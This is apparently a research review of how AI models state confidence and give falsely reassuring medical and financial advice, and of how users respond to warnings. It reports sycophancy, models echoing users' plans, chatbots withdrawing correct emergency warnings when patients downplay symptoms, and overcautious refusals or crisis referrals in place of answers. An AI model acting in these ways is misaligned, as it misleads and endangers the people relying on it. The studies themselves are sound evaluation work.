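A model's wording is useful as a warning only if it reflects the model's internal confidence. Researchers can compare this wording with signs of internal confidence, such as the probability the model gives to an answer or how often it repeats the answer when asked again. They can also compare stated confidence with accuracy, which is the usual meaning of calibration. High internal confidence does not guarantee that an answer is right, because a model may repeat the same mistake every time.

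Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On individual questions in the classification tasks, the average correlation between these ratings and the probability the model gave to its answer was only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, were also worse calibrated, with an average gap of 29 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, compared with 19 for models without it.

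Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found instead that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of models' stated confidence across seven languages, but worsened that of their internal probabilities. The studies used different questions and prompts, so it isn't clear which result is more general. But Terranova and colleagues also found that confidence stated as a number was the least reliable signal they compared, and that verbal hedges were more reliable than numbers but less reliable than internal probabilities.

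Newer models have similar difficulties. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have since had successors. To allow for a model using phrases like "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, they measured the model's average confidence when it used each phrase. They judged confidence by how rarely repeated answers contradicted the first.

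The phrases were poor guides even to the models' own confidence. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase on one set of questions to predict its confidence on another, they were off by 26 percentage points on average. The error for Gemini 3.1 Pro was smaller, at 12 points, but partly because its confidence hardly varied from one phrase to the next. A user who treats "I think" as a stronger warning than "probably" may be assuming a difference that doesn't exist.

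Part of the problem is putting probabilities into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and had them choose from a fixed list of phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but their phrases did not reliably get stronger as the probability rose. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the key statistics directly did not fix this. Most of the nine were small models, and the study did not measure whether the errors made risks sound smaller.

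### Too much hedging and training against flattery

Trained models can also be too vague or too cautious. Vague hedges protect the speaker from being wrong but give the listener little to act on. In the shopping experiment, phrases such as "many experts say" became 26.8% more common after training. GPT-4o-mini used such language in 91% of its answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories.

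Emotional language in a prompt can also make a model less likely to answer. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues surrounded medical questions with emotional remarks, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite similar work by Jackson and colleagues (2025), in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Depending on the model, a worried person may therefore get comfort or no answer at all.

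Developers have begun to correct flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. But the problem has persisted in later tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a 2026 evaluation in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

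One remedy is to subtract points from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making such agreement more common. If the 60% preference in the earlier example were for agreement, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reward gap and restore even odds. They have not trained a model this way, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

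The method depends on software that can detect agreement, including when a model conveys it through selective emphasis. If the software catches only open agreement, training might lead the model to mislead users with carefully chosen facts instead.

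## How often AI advice understates risk in medicine and money

Experiments on training explain why a model might learn to reassure people, but they don't measure how often current products play down a real danger. The best counts come from medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Clinicians can agree on the right urgency for a written case before any model answers it. Advice less urgent than they agreed on is called under-triage, a measurable form of false reassurance, while more urgent advice is called over-triage, a false alarm.

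Many people use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before making that decision.

Clinicians do not always agree on how urgent a case is. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians sorted 112 psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time on average. They agreed more on emergencies and routine cases than on those in between, so a missed emergency is better evidence of a chatbot's error than a disagreement about whether somebody should see a doctor tomorrow or next week.

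### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* the following month. They wrote 30 cases, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether something like a lack of insurance made care hard to get, which produced 960 responses.

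Three physicians set the correct urgency using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single right answer.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the last row of the table, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient, each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Emergencies are the most urgent level, so any triage error there understates the risk. The first row covers the least urgent cases, where an error can only overstate the risk. ChatGPT Health over-triaged the patient in 65% of those responses, though it never sent one to an emergency department.

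In the emergencies it got wrong, the tool often mentioned the danger and then explained it away. It described one asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Another patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and one response said that potassium and creatinine were currently okay, "which is reassuring". Both remarks may be true, but the patients still needed emergency care.

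Irrelevant good news may also have kept ChatGPT Health from showing a warning. It showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same description included normal test results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether reassurance from relatives or friends changed the advice. In borderline vignettes, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when a relative or friend played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) otherwise. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

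Only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a relative's or friend's remark stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer. The remarks clearly made borderline advice less stable, but there is only weak evidence that they made it less urgent.

### How much depends on the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) soon responded to the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, pointing out that it rests on four vignettes describing two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Testing sixteen variants of one asthma case provides little evidence about emergencies in general. In a supplementary check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, Ramaswamy and colleagues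 found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including those responses would cut the rate from 52% to 17%.

The reply also criticises the exam-like prompt, which made the tool choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies to see how much this mattered.

The researchers first tested five models on 17 of their own scenarios. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-like prompt to 70.1% with ordinary patient-style messages. The effect was far larger in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models each chose the letter for emergency care in 0 to 6 of 25 attempts, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

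The second study used the original 60 vignettes and six models, and produced the opposite result.

| Message and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

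Much of the 50% seems to come from how the answers were scored. The models typically told the patient to see a doctor that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scale had no level for "today", so the AI judges placed this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered two such responses safe and appropriate, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

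Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say this does not hold in general. Their first study changed several things at once, including the instructions and the amount of medical detail, so the second is a better guide to the original test. In the second study, the researchers still could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, because the models gave a new answer in each format. They also could not test ChatGPT Health itself. They ran only the basic variant of each vignette, on which ChatGPT Health had originally missed one emergency out of four, so 25% is a fairer comparison for their figures than 52%.

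It would therefore be wrong to say that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but the asthma finding does recur. When the vignette gave only symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt and 2 of 12 letter answers to the patient-style message. Whether that is false reassurance depends on a judgement that doctors dispute. In the diabetic case, which is less disputed, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 5 of the 16 responses that included laboratory results, while the six newly tested models got the case right in every format.

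Products can differ widely on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health test.

### What a longer conversation changes

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that patients would normally answer follow-up questions before getting a recommendation. This is a fair criticism of any test that uses a single message. In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, about 60% of the free-text answers made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported.

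Chatbots can also withdraw a correct warning later in a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma in multi-turn conversations with simulated patients. The chatbots first recognised emergencies such as vaginal bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated patients played the symptoms down without adding any medical information, the chatbots withdrew the warning and ended the conversation.

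In the test's Kenyan deployment, the system initially kept the warning in only two of nine scenarios. After the developers revised it, the versions built on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept the warning in all nine. Developers who test for this failure can apparently reduce it a great deal, at least in the situations tested. Patients who minimise their symptoms may most need a firm answer, because they are already looking for a reason to stay at home.

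### Under-triage beside over-triage

A more recent comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), let models answer freely and scored both kinds of error. In July 2026 the study put 150 patients' questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots through their public websites. Physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

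| Share of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage, all questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, all questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Major safety errors included falsely reassuring patients who had described warning signs. The physicians gave no credit for a general disclaimer if the main advice was unsafe.

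A third of the questions described emergencies, a much larger share than a chatbot would normally receive, so the overall rates do not estimate what happens in daily use. The high-risk row is more informative, but it covers only 50 questions per model, so ChatGPT's 8% represents four answers.

Over-triage varied little between the three models, and chance could explain the differences. Grok's extra under-triage therefore did not come with fewer false alarms. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a similar pattern. ChatGPT under-triaged 10.0% of cases and over-triaged 7.8%, Gemini under-triaged 15.6% and over-triaged 8.9%, and Doubao under-triaged 22.2% and over-triaged 11.1%. Doubao gave the most false reassurance and also raised the most false alarms, as one would expect if it was worse at judging urgency.

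Weilnhammer and colleagues found a strong bias towards caution instead. Fifteen chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), and in 763 of their 786 errors they rated the case too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the models cautious about mental health, but the late-life depression results show that the subject alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers also told the models that their task was triage and defined the four levels, though the bias remained when they removed those instructions.

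Even these cautious models could be falsely reassuring. In the emergencies they missed, they often identified that the patient was getting much worse, but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence as a reason to wait a day or two. ChatGPT Health made much the same mistake with the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. The cautious models rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, but also in 96% of all their answers, so the rating did not help users spot the dangerous ones.

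A low under-triage rate does not by itself make advice useful. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, note that always recommending the emergency department would have missed none of their 25 emergencies but sent all 25 other patients there needlessly. The six models they tested recognised between 93% and 100% of emergencies and sent no more than 4% of the other cases to the emergency department, even though some vignettes contained misleading reassurance from patients or relatives. The models were less reliable at distinguishing patients who needed an outpatient appointment from those who could stay at home.

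Some over-triage may be avoidable without missing more emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots ranked the psychiatric cases in a similar order but set different cutoffs between urgency levels. They worked out a correction for each chatbot and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. Nobody has yet tried the corrections on new cases.

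### Evidence from real patients

The triage tests above used written questions or simulated patients, and none tracked what people did after reading the advice. Evidence from real care is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for prospective studies of triage tools in family practices and similar settings up to November 2025. It found four, all of older tools that follow fixed rules, and none of chatbots based on language models. The older tools under-triaged 2% to 17.2% of patients and over-triaged 8% to 29%, but the studies defined these errors differently.

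*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) instead used 15,555 real conversations from four countries in the Global South. About one in five received a high-risk rating when the researchers scored responses in isolation, and safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. A high-risk rating can reflect problems other than reassurance, so this figure is not comparable with the under-triage rates.

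### Wrong facts and missing risks in money advice

The right answer to a money question is often harder to decide in advance than the answer to a medical one. Doctors can usually agree that a stroke is an emergency, but how much of someone's savings belongs in shares depends on when they need the money, how much they can afford to lose and how they feel about losing it. Consumer tests therefore rely heavily on questions with a checkable answer, such as a tax rate or a legal limit.

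In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its experts gave them overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The real allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the mistake. A saver who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules.

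Which? ran a second test in 2026, putting 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The answers contained factual errors, but not all of these understated a risk, and some answers that left out a risk may have contained no false statements.

| What the answer did | Wrong fact | Understated risk |
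|---|---|---|
| Recommended a savings account that does not exist | Yes | No |
| Stated that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions | Yes, for the UK | Yes |
| Gave investment tips without the risks or the advice to hold shares for at least five years | Not necessarily | Yes |

The insurance answer is the most worrying of the three. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period in the AI's answer might leave out a heart problem from last year and not learn that the policy didn't cover it until they made a claim. Buyers of payment protection insurance had similar trouble with pre-existing conditions.

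A test that marks only accuracy would catch the first two answers but could miss the third. Which? also gave marks for "ethical responsibility", which its 2025 test defined as whether clear warnings accompanied the information. In 2026 the tools' scores on this ranged from 47% for Perplexity to 69% for Gemini. This criterion comes closest in these tests to measuring understated risk, but a tool could earn marks with a general disclaimer that leaves the actual danger unclear. The tools could describe risks well when asked directly. All five named the potential risks of equity release, a way of borrowing against one's home.

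Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that asking a chatbot for a simple answer can make it leave out important information. The test cannot show how often this happens. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results with its search tool switched on. Wilson called the test a snapshot but argued that many people could be harmed even if only one user in 20 got such answers.

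Researchers testing AI financial advice could borrow a method from Xiao and colleagues. Before any model replied, their panel listed the warning signs that a good answer to each question had to mention. For loan insurance sold to a contract worker, the list would include the exclusion that stops the policy paying out when the worker's contract ends. Experts might disagree about whether to buy the policy but still agree that an answer that omits this exclusion understates the risk.

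### The same client, asked twice

Researchers can also test whether financial advice is consistent, without deciding which portfolio is right. Advisers commonly ask how much risk a client is willing to take, but people's answers change. In an American survey that gave the same households four answers to choose from in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from five providers on 800 of these households. They gave each model the same facts about age, income and wealth twice, once with the household's 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer. The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points among households that had changed their answer. Repeating the same prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation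 in the models explains little of the change.

For a household with $50,000, raising the share in stocks by 30 percentage points puts another $15,000 into stocks. If stocks then fell by 30%, the household would lose $4,500 more.

Some change in advice is reasonable, because people's attitudes shift and the two interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis. But the advice changed by a similar amount, 11 to 18 points, when the researchers used answers that other people had given six months apart with no crisis in between.

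To estimate how much the advice should move, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts about the household predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this rule implies. These ratios depend on assumptions about how reliable the answers are and how each model would treat a perfectly reliable one. If ρ were 0.8, the advice would have moved at most 1.5 times as much as the rule implies, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the excess would nearly disappear.

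The audit does not measure how often models understate risk. The advice could move towards either more or less risk, and nobody knows which portfolio was right for each household. But a client who reads "60% in stocks" is not told that a neighbouring answer might have produced 30%, so the choice can seem more settled than it is. Human advisers may have the same problem. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that the models are worse, although they cite earlier work in which one model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did.

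When the researchers told the models that answers to the risk question were unreliable, most models' advice became steadier, but the average recommended stock allocation for clients unwilling to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%. If a client meant that answer, the higher allocation disregards a clear instruction and could breach the legal duty to give suitable advice.

Asking the client to clarify worked better. In a further test with 200 households, the client's new answer was one level away from the old one. When the client said the change was a mistake, one clarifying question cut the unwanted movement from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models still followed it. The researchers scripted both replies to be unambiguous, but a real client may not be sure which answer was the mistake.

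## How people respond to confident answers and to warnings

Someone who is falsely reassured might notice that the answer is too confident, check it, or put off the decision. Researchers have tested how often users of AI models do any of these things, and whether a warning makes them more careful.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that the model almost always got wrong, so that following it would rarely help.

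In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a repeat of the experiment used stored wrong answers. This time, people without the model declined 44% of the questions, and those with access declined 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

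| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Same experiment, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Same experiment, payment and reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, AI answer shown unasked, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
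| Same experiment, payment and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped only partly. Participants consulted the model a little less often and gave more correct answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the model. In the experiment with 843 people, those with both payment and AI access got about 76% of the questions wrong, compared with 32% for those with payment alone. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss over six questions of about 36 cents with AI access and 3 cents without it.

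Without payment, the share of correct answers fell by about two-thirds, so the model must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Participants in the 812-person experiment were also more confident with the model, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it. They rated their confidence after every question, including those they declined to answer, so a small part of the rise may be due to people declining fewer questions when they had the model. But even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, average confidence on the questions people answered without the model would have been only about 36.

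Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Under the payment rule, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a person who believed the model was that reliable acted reasonably, even though the belief was mistaken.

Film trivia is also very different from a personal risk, because a borrower has more than ten cents to lose and has relevant knowledge of their own job and health. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the six questions correctly, so the experiments measure how bad advice affects people, not how often they get it.

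### People trust the answers more than the model does

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examined this kind of mistaken belief by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence the model assigned to them, and checking both against accuracy. It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people are 85% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the gap for that group is 25 percentage points.

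People's confidence was much less accurate than the models' on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The models were overconfident too, but their internal probabilities contained useful information about uncertainty that readers could not get from the standard explanations.

### Acting on advice about one's own life

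The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a trial closer to everyday use. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, now an older model. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the model's advice.

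The researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Because everyone received this warning, the trial cannot measure its effect, but the warning evidently did not stop most people from acting on the advice.

In the hobby group, 60% also reported following the model's suggestions, so much of the 75% may reflect a general willingness to try things, or to tell researchers so. The advice also seems to have been mostly safe, and following good advice is not overreliance. A filter blocked messages that another model had flagged, and a later review judged 0.09% of all the model's messages potentially harmful.

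More than 60% of people followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance to what is at risk. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not vary the stakes, and people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, at 62%. More experienced chatbot users followed advice more often, so experience had not obviously made them more cautious. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, although sycophancy overall made no clear difference.

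People can also admire an adviser without changing their plans. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 prize from a real lottery between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody.

Participants rated the model as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also thought it agreed with them more and reassured them more about their initial plan. In the transcripts, the model affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone.

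Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Chance could explain these differences. The data fit anything from a £10 drop to a £1 rise after talking to the model, compared with no advice, so a modest effect is still possible.

The result is less comforting for somebody with a bad plan. The sums the model suggested in conversation averaged £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its answers had apparently moved towards the user's view. Similarly, an adviser who agrees with a borrower already set on an unsuitable loan does not change the decision, but does harm by not objecting.

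Some evidence also suggests that people reject advice when the reasons for it are poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from AI. This tendency offers limited protection against reassuring answers about risk, because those often come with plausible reasons.

### When people miss a correct warning

Advice can also fail for reasons other than too much trust. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations. Participants named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches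 or their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full written case, but 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

On urgency, the models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Using the models therefore did not correct this tendency, though it did not clearly worsen it.

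Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer. When two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

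Even when the model suggested the right condition, the participant had to recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

People in the film experiments accepted a single wrong answer, while people in the medical study overlooked a right one among several. In both cases they had trouble telling good advice from bad. A warning that lowers trust in everything the model writes would help people reject wrong answers, but might also make them more likely to overlook right ones.

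All three medical models are now out of date. Newer ones may ask better questions, but testing them without real users would be a poor way to find out. When the researchers replaced their participants with simulated ones, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people.

### The FCA's savings pilot

In *Money talks* (2025), the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested how people choose a savings account with help from a chatbot. The 9,305 adults who took part played the role of a saver who could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year, and wanted the best interest rate. They chose from four types of account, and the right choice was a regular saver account.

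| Guidance offered | Chose the right account |
|---|---|
| Written questions and answers | 49% |
| Written questions and answers, plus a chatbot | 48% |
| Chatbot only | 37% |

Users could not type to the chatbot. They could only choose from three preset follow-up questions, and it replied with text that a language model had written in advance. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it, so they saw no guidance.

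That explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even among people in this group who asked at least one follow-up question, only about 40% chose correctly. The way the chatbot presented the information may have made it harder to use. The chatbot-only group understood savings accounts almost as well as the group with written guidance, answering about 83% of questions on them correctly, compared with 85%.

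People who had been offered the chatbot were nevertheless more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. A firm that relied on customer surveys could therefore conclude that a chatbot was helping when it was not. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with errors by AI models, describes a similar result from an experiment on choosing a car. Participants enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

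Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025), who ran the savings pilot, call its results exploratory and highly specific to the setting. They checked the chatbot's text for accuracy beforehand, so the pilot provides evidence about how to deliver correct guidance but does not test the effects of overly reassuring guidance.

### Why a warning on every answer carries no information

Operators commonly respond to the risk of error with a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". How informative the disclaimer is depends on where it appears.

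Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A warning appears on 80 of the wrong answers (80%) and 180 of the right ones (20%). About 31% of the answers with a warning are wrong (80 of 260), compared with about 3% of those without one (20 of 740), so the user can use the warnings to decide which answers to check.

The general formula is

P(wrong, given a warning) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

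where p is the share of answers that are wrong, h is the share of wrong answers with a warning, and f is the share of right answers with one. If h and f are equal, they cancel out and leave p. That happens when the warning is on every answer, and also when it is on a random half of them. The user who sees it faces the same 10% risk as before.

| Where the warning appears | Warned answers that are wrong | Unwarned answers that are wrong |
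|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones | 31% | 3% |
| Half of the answers, at random | 10% | 10% |
| Every answer | 10% | There are none |

Suppose that checking an answer takes £10 worth of effort and always reveals a mistake, and that an undetected mistake costs £140, the average cost of false reassurance in the earlier loan example. Over 1,000 answers, a user who never checks loses £14,000, and one who checks every answer spends £10,000. A user who checks only the answers with a warning spends £2,600 on checking and loses £2,800 to the 20 mistakes that had no warning, a total of £5,400.

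A newcomer may still learn from a universal warning that the model makes mistakes, but can only learn this once. The warning may also prompt someone to check who otherwise wouldn't, and in this example checking everything leaves the user better off than checking nothing. Similarly, "Sponsored" labels cannot help a user tell paid answers from unpaid ones if they appear on both.

A selective warning requires a signal that predicts the model's errors, and such signals can be unreliable. In the psychiatric triage test, a warning on low-confidence answers would have flagged none of the missed emergencies.

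A weak warning signal may even falsely reassure users. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the warning appears on 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. An answer without the warning is still wrong 8.6% of the time, but users may well take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is safe.

### Trials of disclaimers and highlighting

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three kinds of warning in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

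One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions, and only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
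|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because it was the same on every answer. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told good advice from bad by dividing how often they followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

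The disclaimer gave no clue about which advice was wrong, so it could have improved the ratio on the logic questions only by changing how people read the advice. That would fit the results for the jars, where none of the three warnings improved the ratio, since a reader can recheck a logic puzzle but cannot count hidden beans in a photograph. The improvement may also have been chance. The experiment included twelve comparisons of this ratio, and only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was statistically significant, by a narrow margin. People's final accuracy on those questions did not differ reliably between the groups.

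Highlighting made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a person disagrees with a model in 100 cases and the model is right in 90 of them. If the rates in the table held, highlighting would lead the person to reject about two more pieces of bad advice and about 13 more pieces of good advice. The figure of 13 is uncertain because the fall from 66% to 52% could be due to chance, but on the jars highlighting significantly reduced the share of people who fully adopted good advice.

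Even so, rejecting good advice may cost less than following bad advice. If following a bad recommendation costs £1,000 and ignoring a good one costs £50, rejecting the two bad recommendations saves about £1,800 and rejecting the 13 good ones loses about £630, based on unrounded figures. If both mistakes cost the same, highlighting would do more harm than good. A warning that suits an assistant for emergency symptoms may therefore be wrong for one that compares phone contracts.

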